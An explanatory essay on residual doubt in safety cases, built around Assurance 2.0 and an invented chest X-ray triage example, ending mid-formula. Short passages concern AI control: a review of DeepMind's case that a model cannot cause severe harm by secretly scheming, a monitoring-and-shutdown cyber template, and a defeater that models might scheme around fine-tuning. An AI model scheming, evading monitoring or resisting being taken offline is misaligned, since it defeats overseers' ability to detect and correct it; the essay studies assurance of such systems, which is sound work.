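# Residual doubt in safety arguments: how a case can be sound yet uncertain, and how to decide whether to accept it

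## What a safety argument is, and how a flaw differs from a doubt

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, and some developers of advanced AI have begun to as well. The developer usually prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy the system. A reviewer then checks it, and a decision-maker, who may be a company board or a regulator, accepts or rejects the system.

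Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance once meant following set rules of product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they have a convincing argument that it is safe. Other critics object that an adequate safety case is so hard to write and review that a finished one can give false comfort. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

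Many engineers use the broader term "assurance case", since the same kind of argument can support a claim about security or availability. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), recommends using the case throughout a system's life to decide whether to deploy, change or retire the system, or collect more evidence about it. The guidance lists developers, operators, regulators and members of the public affected by the system as having an interest in the case.

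Testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough when failures must be very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) go through the arithmetic for airliners in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Under American guidance, a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. These aircraft make about 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no worse than about one in a billion hours. Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has roughly an even chance of running for another n. Testers would therefore need about a billion failure-free hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running in parallel, this would take more than a century.

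Regulators still certify airliners because they also know how engineers designed and checked the system. This gives them reason to believe, before the final tests, that it has few or no critical faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if regulators are 95% confident of this, n hours without failure support a forecast of another 10n failure-free hours. A safety case sets out the reasons for that confidence so that other people can challenge them.

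### The parts of the argument

A hypothetical hospital wants software that examines each new chest X-ray and moves any that show a collapsed lung to the front of the radiologists' queue. A radiologist still reads every X-ray, so if the software misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist can still find it, though the patient may wait a little longer than before because other X-rays have moved ahead. The software and its test figures are also invented, but *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reviews several real tools of this kind.

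The hospital's argument, much simplified, looks like this:

- Top claim: the software is reliable enough for this hospital to use it in ordering the queue, with a radiologist reading every film.
  - Subclaim: on films like those in its tests, the software moves nearly every collapsed lung to the front.
    - Leaf (evidence): the test results.
  - Side-claim: the films in daily use are like those in the tests.
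    - Leaf (assumption): the scanners stay as they were during the tests.
    - Leaf (doubt): the software may do worse on films from portable scanners.

The top claim is the main statement that the case sets out to support. Subclaims are the smaller statements that together support it, and in a full case they have subclaims of their own, several layers deep. Each branch ends in a leaf, a point with nothing beneath it, which is either evidence, an assumption or an accepted doubt. (A large case may also end a branch with a pointer to a separate case.)

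A side-claim states the conditions under which a step of the argument holds. The step has the form "if W and S, then C", where W is the side-claim, S is the subclaim and C is the claim they support. Logically, W is another subclaim, but engineers keep it separate so that reviewers can see what the step depends on. For instance, a safety case often goes through a system hazard by hazard. The side-claim is then that the list of hazards is complete, which is hard to support. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, point out that analysts are often unsure what causes what when complicated systems interact, which makes them more likely to overlook an unsafe situation.

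Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from what the measurement means for the system. In their example from the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had come back from combat and found more per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the count covered only planes that had survived, and that planes with heavy engine damage had not returned. The count therefore didn't justify armouring the fuselage, though it had seemed to. The hospital could make the same mistake by testing its software only on collapsed lungs that a radiologist had caught quickly, since these are likely to be the easy ones.

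Evidence supports the doubt about portable scanners. Staff use these machines for patients too ill to travel to the X-ray department, many of whom have to lie on their backs. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product on films of patients in that position and checked the results against CT scans. The software found 61.0% of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). They also cite earlier work in which a similar system did worse on patients lying down than on patients sitting or standing.

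### Valid, sound and still uncertain

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. SCSC uses the example of Socrates: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. If "Socrates" turns out to be a cat named after the philosopher, the argument is still valid because its form has not changed, but it is unsound because one of its premises is false. The hospital's argument would also become unsound if someone replaced the scanners a month after the tests.

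In textbook logic, a sound argument is a valid one with true premises. Nobody can know for certain that every premise about a real system is true, so a safety case cannot be held to that standard. Bloomfield and Rushby ask instead that the justification for each premise be "indefeasible", meaning that assessors have considered every credible objection and are confident that none remains that would change the decision. Calling a safety case sound is therefore a judgement about its premises, and that judgement can be wrong.

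They also want each step to be deductive, so that the claims below a step guarantee the one above it. They argue that if the lower claims merely suggest the upper one, either the reasoning is bad or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a defect. Their *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) allows for steps where nobody can meet this strict demand, but it requires the argument's author to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

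A case either meets all these conditions or it doesn't, but people can be more or less confident in the top claim of a sound case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weakening the evidence in a sound case, for example by testing the code to a less demanding standard and lowering the threshold for what counts as enough. The weaker case is still sound by its own threshold, but anyone would have less confidence in it. Expressed as a number, confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus that probability.

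### Lack of knowledge and the play of chance

Engineers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more evidence can reduce. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world. More data can improve an estimate of its distribution, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes, but the variation itself remains.

The hospital faces both. It does not know whether its software misses 1% or 7% of collapsed lungs on portable films, but it could find out by testing more films. Even if it learned that the rate was exactly 1%, it could not predict which patients the software would miss, or how many. Among 300 collapsed lungs, the software would miss three on average, but about one time in twenty it would miss none.

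How much uncertainty counts as chance, and how much as lack of knowledge, depends on how closely somebody looks. A coin toss is the usual example of chance, but a person who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than by guessing. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the two kinds are clearly distinct only within a given model, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between them as a decision about where to stop refining. For example, Nakamura and colleagues found that when a patient lay twisted during an X-ray, the odds that the software would detect a collapsed lung were about a sixth of what they otherwise were. These misses will look random to an analyst who does not record the patient's position, but recording it partly explains them and lets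 the analyst ask for a second film.

It can also be uncertain whether the analyst has chosen the right categories, which *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls ontological uncertainty. The invented hospital assumes a single miss rate for portable films. In the Tokyo study, the software found 97.4% of large collapsed lungs and 44.9% of small ones, so the overall figure of 61.0% describes neither group. Testing more films with the same mix of large and small collapses would make the overall figure more precise without revealing the difference.

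### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence in the argument might be wrong. For example, "the test set contained too few portable films to support the side-claim" is a defeater because somebody can investigate whether it is true. The worry that "something could go wrong with portable films" is too vague to be one. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, where evidence contradicts a claim, from undercutting ones, where the support for the claim is too weak, as in "we did some testing, but not enough of it".

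*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents a rebutting defeater to a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because this would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the outage, without any concealment.

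Once somebody has raised a defeater, the people making the case investigate it. If they refute it, the argument stands as before. If they confirm it, they have to change the argument or the system, unless they judge the problem insignificant and knowingly leave it in place. A defeater that they have examined and knowingly left in the case is a residual doubt. The residual risk is the harm it could lead to, weighted by how likely that harm is. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a residual doubt only if the people making the case can show that this risk is small.

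A residual doubt is different from something nobody thought of. In the 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will always remain, but say that a case is undermined when there may be doubts its authors don't know about or haven't consciously dealt with.

### Six misses in forty, and none in forty

To investigate its doubt, the hospital collects 40 films from portable scanners, each showing a collapsed lung, and runs the software on them.

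Suppose first that the software misses 6 of the 40 films, an observed miss rate of 15%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be lower, but if it were below about 6.7%, six or more misses would turn up less than 5% of the time. If the hospital's limit is below that figure, it has good evidence that the software exceeds the limit. The design then has a flaw, a known defect that somebody has to correct or guard against.

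Now suppose that the software misses none. It is tempting to read this as a miss rate of zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, warn medical researchers against the same inference, from no side effects in a few patients to a harmless treatment, and derive the bound that should replace it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding a single collapsed lung is 1 − p, and the chance of finding 40 in a row is (1 − p)^40. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

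(1 − p)^40 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

So after 40 films without a miss, the rate could still be as high as about 7.2%. With 300 films and no miss, the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends that people who monitor drug safety use a quick check called the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of cases. It gives 7.5% for 40 films and 1% for 300.

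The 95% means that the method yields a bound at or above the true rate at least 95 times in 100, not that the software has a 95% chance of being good enough. The formula also assumes that the films are independent of one another and typical of those in daily use. Forty films from a dozen patients would contain less information than forty from forty patients, so Nakamura and colleagues adjusted their own figures where one patient had supplied several images.

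With a true miss rate of 7%, a test on 40 films would produce no misses about one time in eighteen, and six or more about as often, so the same software could produce either result. Six misses are a flaw because they show a shortfall in the software's performance, whereas a clean run of 40 leaves a doubt because the hospital still doesn't know enough about that performance. SCSC makes nearly the same distinction when it asks safety case writers to report deficiencies "in known performance or in the evidence of performance".

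A flaw and a doubt therefore need different remedies. After six misses, further testing would mainly measure the defect more exactly, and 45 misses in 300 films would be no more reassuring. The hospital's supplier can instead examine the six missed films to see whether the patients lay twisted or the pockets of air were small. In the Tokyo study, the pockets tended to be smaller in the collapsed lungs that the software missed (a median of 13 mm across, against 35 mm in those it found). The supplier can then redesign the software to correct a specific fault. Until then, the hospital can guard against the flaw by not using the software on portable films.

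After a clean run, the supplier has nothing to repair. A redesign would be guesswork, and the 40 results would not count as evidence for the new version. The hospital has three sensible options. It can test more films, use the software only on films from its fixed scanners, or accept the doubt and record it, if a miss rate of 7.2% would be tolerable when a miss means a longer wait.

Gathering more evidence may take years. In two years at the University of Tokyo Hospital, Nakamura and colleagues found 122 suitable X-ray and CT pairs from 97 patients with a collapsed lung. At that pace, collecting 300 would take about five years, though a hospital that accepted a weaker check could do it sooner, because they counted only X-rays taken within six hours of a CT scan. The new evidence may also reveal a flaw. If the true miss rate is 5%, another 260 X-rays will almost certainly expose some misses,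 showing that what had seemed a doubt was an undiscovered flaw.

### Where the line blurs

The distinction is less clear when the system's design causes the doubt. If the supplier updates the software every month, films tested in March are weak evidence about the different version running in June. At the Tokyo rate, the hospital would collect about five suitable films before each update, and after five films without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 45%. Waiting longer does not help, because the count restarts every month. The hospital formally has a doubt and no known defect, but it cannot resolve the doubt in the usual way, by collecting more evidence, unless the design changes.

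In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) sort systems by how far anyone can observe and test them. If a system exists and behaves within known bounds, testers can check a claim directly against it, and little doubt remains. If it exists but will meet more situations than anyone can test, they can check only part of the claim, and the safety case has to make the residual doubt explicit. If nobody has built the system yet, the argument rests on predecessors and theory or, if the system has no precedent, on analogy. A system's place in this order is partly a choice, because changing its design or its safety case can move it into a category where testing is possible.

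This suggests asking whether evidence that takes reasonable effort to gather could reduce a doubt without changing the design. If so, the doubt is ordinary. If not, but another workable design would make it possible, there is a good case for treating the difficulty of testing as a flaw in itself. The invented supplier could freeze each version for a year, or rerun a fixed library of portable films after every update. But features that make a system hard to test often serve a purpose. A monthly update might fix misses that a frozen version would keep making, so a hospital that insisted on the frozen version would be able to measure its miss rate but might be giving up a lower one.

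## The view that soundness comes first and small doubts may then be accepted

Bloomfield and Rushby call their method Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield had assessed software for nuclear reactors, and Rushby had worked in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. Their method addresses the hospital's problem in a fixed order. The people making the case first ask whether the argument holds, which is a yes-or-no question. They then search for reasons why it might not, and decide which remaining doubts they can accept. Last, they can choose to put a number on their confidence.

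Requiring the whole case to be indefeasible also lets developers and assessors stop work once no credible new information would change the decision. The hospital doesn't need to find out whether its software misses 1% or 3% of collapsed lungs on portable films if it would use the software either way.

### Why each step must guarantee its conclusion

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) borrows an example from a tutorial by Holloway, who used it only as an illustration. Jon, a teenager, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver. The argument has four supports: Tim meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life at the moment is likely to make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby find these reasonable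 but ask whether they are the most important topics and whether they are enough.

The four supports make it likely that Tim is safe but don't guarantee it, because all four could be true of a boy who has never driven at night. Under Assurance 2.0, the father would have to add a side-claim, such as "a driver who meets these four conditions is safe enough for this trip". If the side-claim and all four supports are true, the conclusion must be true.

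The father learns nothing new about Tim from the added sentence, and anyone can make any argument deductive by adding one like it. But the sentence gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge. Night driving, which before caused only vague unease about the argument, is now a defeater of that claim. The father can also see what evidence he lacks, such as accident statistics for young men. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, report that conditions of this kind are "often the main source of residual doubt".

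When nobody can fully support the side-claim, the people making the case may attach a defeater to the step, admitting that something could be missing. They may then accept this doubt as residual if the risk is small enough. The step then guarantees its conclusion except for that one named gap.

Assurance 2.0 allows only a few kinds of step, so software can check an argument's validity from its structure, by confirming that everything connects to a single top claim and every branch ends in a permitted leaf. Software can't assess whether the steps are convincing, so people have to read the justification for each one and judge whether the lower claims guarantee the upper one.

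### When a premise counts as true

Logic treats a premise as true or false, whereas evidence only makes it more or less likely. To get from one to the other, Bloomfield and Rushby use "confirmation measures", which gauge how strongly evidence E supports a claim C. One of them goes back to the codebreaking work of Good and Turing in the Second World War. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

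Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The hospital's clean run of 40 portable films has a 67% chance of occurring if the true miss rate is 1%, and a 5.5% chance if it is 7%. The run is therefore about 12 times as likely at the lower rate, which gives a score of 1.1 (the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). If the alternative to 1% is 3% instead, the chance of a clean run at that rate is 30%, so the ratio falls to 2.3 and the score to 0.35. The 40 films are thus fairly strong evidence against a rate of 7% but weak evidence against 3%. Whether they are enough depends on which of those rates would change the hospital's decision. Assessors can also apply the idea without numbers.

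Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that once the evidence is weighty enough, assessors proceed as if the premise were true. A case accepted this way can be sound and still uncertain. If the premises were true and each step guaranteed its conclusion, the top claim would have to be true. But the assessor may have set the threshold too low or overlooked an objection, so the remaining doubt about the top claim is doubt about whether she judged correctly.

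Bloomfield and Rushby say that indefeasible assurance is not certainty. Developers can reduce the remaining uncertainty at a cost but can't eliminate it, so somebody has to choose a threshold that balances cost against confidence.

Some premises are also known to be strictly false. One is the hospital's single miss rate for portable films, which ignores the size of the collapse. *Understanding* (2026) relates such assumptions to what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods", statements that aren't strictly true but help people to understand something. In Assurance 2.0, a side-claim can justify using such a falsehood. The hospital could claim, for instance, that large and small collapses occur in the same proportions in daily use as in the tests, in which case a single average is good enough. According to the paper, Assurance 2.0 still needs a more explicit way to represent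 these falsehoods.

### The life of a defeater

Suppose a radiographer reads the hospital's case and objects to the side-claim that the films in daily use are like those in the tests, writing, "I'm not sure about portable scanners." In Assurance 2.0, her remark goes into the argument diagram as a doubt about that side-claim. From then until somebody deals with the doubt, the side-claim and every claim above it, including the top claim, count as unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to raise such doubts about their own work to guard against confirmation bias.

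The hospital then either dismisses the remark as unwarranted or restates it as a specific defeater, namely that the test set contained too few portable films. In the second case, it writes a small separate argument about the defeater, with its own evidence.

The investigation may refute the defeater. For example, the supplier may have tested another 300 portable films without a miss and left them out of its report. The hospital records this as a second defeater, aimed at the first, and the side-claim is restored. The hospital keeps the refuted defeater on file so that the next reader with the same worry can see the answer.

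Alternatively, the hospital runs its own trial and the software misses six films out of 40, which sustains the defeater. The top claim is now unsupported, but Assurance 2.0 does not mark it as false, because losing support does not prove a claim false. The hospital then limits the software to fixed scanners and narrows the top claim to match. The defeater no longer applies to the revised argument, but the hospital keeps it with a note of the problem and the remedy.

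If the software misses none of the 40 films, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 7.2%. A hospital that wanted to rule out any miss rate above 5% has then neither refuted nor sustained the defeater. Barrett and colleagues point out that such a defeater leaves the claim unsupported, so the hospital can't stop there. If it marks the defeater as an accepted residual doubt, the top claim counts as supported again, although nobody has learned anything new about the software.

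A decision like this needs a written reason. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, covering the rationale, the severity and the assumptions behind the judgement. A reviewer can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change. The hospital's record would include the assumption that a radiologist reads every film.

### What acceptance requires

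When Bloomfield and Rushby judge whether a case is sound, they ignore its residual doubts, assuming that the consequences are insignificant. The people making the case must justify this assumption by showing, for each doubt, that the chance of having wrongly called it residual, combined with its worst possible consequence, is below a threshold for concern.

They sort the resulting risks into four grades:

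- **Significant:** the doubt poses a risk above the threshold on its own. Nobody may accept it, and the developers have to eliminate or reduce it.
- **Minor:** the doubt is below the threshold on its own, but many like it might together exceed it.
- **Manageable:** a class of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind would together stay below the threshold.

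At the final assessment, the only doubts left should be negligible ones and minor ones that are manageable as a class.

Their main example is static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it and tries to prove that certain errors cannot occur. When the tool can't find a proof, it issues a warning, and a person decides whether it is a false alarm. People sometimes get this wrong, so each decision leaves a minor doubt. Ten such doubts might be acceptable, but not a hundred (the numbers are only illustrative). In the worst case, every dismissed warning was a real bug, and a hundred bugs that each cause trouble very rarely could together cause it unacceptably often. With that many doubts, the developers would need a better proving tool or a second kind of analysis. Warnings about programming style, by contrast, may be negligible however many there are, depending on local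 policy.

An older method counts how many defeaters the developers have resolved, as in "seven out of nine". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this method assumes confidence rises with each resolved defeater but does not define by how much. The grades are meant to show whether the two remaining defeaters concern programming style or a missing hazard, which the count does not show.

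We need a few more invented figures to grade the doubt about portable scanners. Suppose the hospital sees 60 collapsed lungs a year on portable films. With a miss rate of 7.2%, the software would miss about four of them, and those films would wait in the ordinary queue. If the software moves one film in twenty to the front, the others would wait about 5% longer on average, by simple queueing arithmetic. A film that used to wait two hours would wait about six minutes more.

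However, the duty concerns the worst consequence, which is much worse than six minutes. A collapsed lung can kill if pressure builds up in the chest, and patients who need a portable scanner are often very ill already. Doctors on the wards might come to treat an unflagged film as an all-clear and stop phoning the radiologist about patients who worry them. A patient the software missed could then wait far longer than before. The hospital has to show that this is unlikely, for example by letting only radiologists see the flags.

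If it can, the doubt is minor, but otherwise the doubt is significant, even though the test results are the same. The doubt would be hard to call negligible, because similar doubts could arise about children or patients with chest drains, and each group would add more missed films.

### Doubts about reasoning, evidence and context

Bloomfield and Rushby also classify residual doubts by where they occur in the argument. A "deductiveness doubt" is the suspicion that a step leaves something out. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults because experience suggests that two are enough, but a third could occur. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to record this doubt as an open defeater rather than as an assumption with a probability attached, because a defeater is harder to overlook.

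An "evidential doubt" is a small weakness that runs through many pieces of evidence, such as the human review of static-analysis warnings. An assessor could lower her confidence in each piece slightly, but the combined effect might then go unnoticed.

An "interior doubt" arises when the logic of a step is correct but the step may not apply to the system. Developers may sometimes accept the doubt if the only problem is an unconvincing written justification. If they suspect that the step itself is wrong, they have to investigate and can't call the doubt residual.

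Barrett and colleagues adopt these types for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, and suggest adding "contextual doubt", which covers factors outside the developer's control that affect safety. The hospital would have a contextual doubt if a nearby intensive care unit might close and send it many more patients who need portable scanners.

They call their analysis preliminary, and the new type overlaps with the old ones. Bloomfield and Rushby already treat an unexpected third fault as a deductiveness doubt, even though its cause may lie in the environment. The label is still useful because testing before operation can't settle a doubt about how the environment will change. Somebody has to keep checking the case once the system is running, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

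However, checking can also be open to doubt. Barrett and colleagues worked with a template for arguing that an AI model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Their version includes the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They suppose some doubt remains about whether monitoring would detect the attack within the first day. Before accepting that doubt, the developer would have to estimate how likely a delay is and how much damage the attack could do in the meantime. But the template relies on monitoring because nobody can describe these attacks in advance.

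Barrett and colleagues observe that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment here but provides no method for it. They suggest that the developer could argue that the system and its surroundings are resilient enough to cope with unforeseen attacks. If that argument also fails, the claim is unsupported under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, because nobody has shown that the risk is small.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper deals mainly with conventional systems, which developers can understand almost completely. In their 2022 report, they warn that systems based on machine learning may lack the kind of design that gives people reasons to believe claims about them. Developers can instead place such a component where little depends on it. The hospital does this by having a radiologist read every film, and most of the argument for accepting the remaining doubt depends on that arrangement.

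### Who sets the threshold?

For now, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on "best-efforts expert review" to assess the risks and set the threshold. They hope that historical data and cautious probability models will help later. The experts may work for the developer, which usually wants the case to be accepted.

An independent assessor provides some check. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the assessor finish with a "sentencing statement", in which she declares the system adequately safe or unsafe, or the case insufficient to decide. She also explains how she explored the doubts and what evidence could have proved the claim wrong. This makes one person answerable for the judgement, but it does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

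The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to choose their own definition of "severe harm". The case was about severe harm but did not define it, and the company had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers settled on losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Reviewers who chose different figures might have held the same argument to a higher or lower standard.

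The duty to justify residual doubts was useful even without an agreed threshold, because the reviewers could still see that Google DeepMind had not compared its doubts with any threshold. The company had listed several defeaters to its own argument and stated that the case would nevertheless hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable, so the reviewers concluded that nobody could accept them.

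This is limited evidence for the method. The reviewers, who included Bloomfield, could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a real deployment or had written it purely as research. There is also little experience with the method elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

### Is the reasoning circular?

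Bloomfield and Rushby assess the risk from each residual doubt separately and ignore only the doubts whose risk is insignificant. If a risk is too high, the doubt becomes an ordinary defeater again, and the case is no longer sound until somebody deals with it. This answers an objection they raise themselves, that it looks circular to call a case sound by assuming its residual doubts are insignificant. They would be gaining "confidence in the absence of faults by ignoring the remaining doubts" that might expose those faults.

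This answer works as long as the risk assessment does not depend on the conclusion it is meant to support. The hospital would be arguing in a circle if it dismissed the doubt about portable films on the grounds that its software was reliable. It avoids this by citing the radiologist and the short queue, which it can check without assuming anything about the software's accuracy.

A weakness remains even when the reasoning is not circular. The verdict of soundness depends on the claim that the residual doubts are insignificant, yet expert opinion may be enough to support this claim, while the other premises need weighty evidence and a justification that survives every credible objection. The hospital might test hundreds of films and then rely on one manager's belief that doctors on the wards will never see the flags. It could do better under Assurance 2.0 by making "only radiologists see the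 flags" a claim in the argument and supporting it with evidence, such as a record of who has access to the flags.

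## The view that doubt should be a number carried up to the top claim

Assurance 2.0 gives a sound case the same verdict whether its premises passed easily or only just. Assessors who want to see the difference can take an optional last step, in which they give each leaf a probability and calculate one for every claim above it, up to the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried this on their cyber example.

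### What the numbers are for

People read verbal ratings differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, where officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. As a counterexample, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers were seriously worried about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of unknowns.

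With a number on every claim, a developer can see which part of the argument contributes most of the doubt and can compare two versions of the argument. For instance, DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, has five levels of rigour because a fault in some software matters less than a fault in the flight controls. Calculating confidence could help developers judge how much of it they lose by using weaker evidence for the less critical software.

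Barrett and colleagues add that a number could help developers decide when they have done enough safety work. Aviation and car-making have standards that match the amount of safety work to the risk, but frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers have to decide for themselves.

### How a leaf gets its probability

If the leaf is an assumption, assessors or outside experts estimate how likely it is to be true, sometimes from historical records. If the leaf is evidence, they estimate P(C | E), the probability that the claim C is true given the evidence E. Unlike Good's measure, this probability also depends on what the assessor believed before seeing the evidence.

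Suppose for simplicity that the software's miss rate on portable films is either 1% or 7%. The clean run of 40 films is about 12 times as likely at 1% as at 7%. An assessor who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be 92% confident in the lower one. A colleague who had given the lower rate only a 20% chance should now be 75% confident in it. Both saw the same films and calculated correctly, so a reader told only "92%" cannot tell how much of that confidence came from the test.

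The assessor then allows for doubt about the side-claim and for any weakness in the inference. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, she is 80% confident in a subclaim about testing and 90% confident in the side-claim. She multiplies these and reduces the result by 5% to allow for doubt about the inference from the tests to what they mean for the program. Her confidence in the parent claim is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68.4%.

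### A panel of language models

Some leaves are about the future. Barrett and colleagues' cyber example includes the claim that a developer would take its AI model offline within a day of learning that the safety case no longer held. No test can settle whether executives would do this when it cost them money.

Forecasters sometimes handle such questions with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They told each copy to play one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. The rounds continued until the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, for at most five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers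 changed least between rounds.

They tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions dated from December 2023 or later, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Its members also tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

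The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to be confirmed. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the other, for the possibility that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour.

Such agreement is good evidence that the method is repeatable but weak evidence that it is accurate, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share its mistakes. Good calibration on Metaculus is only a little more reassuring. A panel that answered every question with the overall share of "yes" outcomes would be well calibrated, yet it could not tell a likely event from an unlikely one. Metaculus questions also eventually have known answers, whereas it is unclear what would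 show that 67% was the right figure for "developers are disincentivized from shutdowns". Barrett and colleagues call their confidence in the method preliminary and suggest adding human experts to the panel.

### When the argument needs every premise

The hospital's argument has three leaves, and the top claim needs all of them. Suppose the assessors give these (invented) doubts:

- 2% that the test results are misleading about films like those in the tests
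- 3% that the scanners will not stay as they were
- 5% that the software does worse on portable films by enough to matter

If all three premises are true, so is the top claim, because each step guarantees its conclusion. The top claim can therefore be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, since adding them counts any overlap more than once. This gives the "sum of doubts" rule:

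doubt in the parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

For the hospital, the doubt in the top claim is at most 2% + 3% + 5% = 10%.

If the premises are also independent, the chance that all of them are true is the product of their probabilities:

confidence in the parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Here it is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.903, which leaves a doubt of 9.7%. The missing 0.3 points are the cases in which two or three premises fail together, which the sum counted more than once. (Barrett and colleagues write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when no two of them can come true together.)

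The sum of doubts holds however the premises are related, so an assessor can use it without knowing how they depend on each other. The premises might well be related. If the hospital moved to a new building, it might replace its fixed scanners and start using portable ones for sicker patients, and two premises would fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the other premises fail only when the most doubtful one does, the chance that at least one premise fails is 5%. The sum would then overstate the doubt, but it can never understate it if the leaf figures are right.

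In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby also defend the product without assuming independence. Every claim in a sound argument must be true, so they suppose that an assessor judges each premise as if the others held. Her figures are then conditional on one another, so she can multiply them. They concede that some people will find this too bold and prefer the sum.

### A failed premise does not make the system unsafe

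The hospital's 10% is an upper limit on the chance that its software is not reliable enough. The actual chance may be lower, because a claim that has lost its support can still be true. If the hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the software may read the new films just as well.

An assessor could estimate how likely the top claim is to be true even if a premise is false. In the hospital's case, if the premises are independent, there is a 9.7% chance that at least one is false. If the software would still be reliable enough in 60% of those cases, the doubt in the top claim is 40% of 9.7%, or about 4%. But there is no evidence for the 60%, because the argument covers only what follows if the premises are true.

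Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, prefer to label each claim "true", "false" or "uncertain" and carry that label up the argument. Several of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. Under their rule, a claim is uncertain whenever its side-claim is false or uncertain. They show how to turn this rule into arithmetic by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true when the side-claim fails. That would raise the hospital's confidence from 90.3% to 94.2%, but they warn against the conversion because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

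Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report uses the chance of being wrong in a different way, to estimate the overall risk:

R = P × R(argument right) + (1 − P) × R(without the argument)

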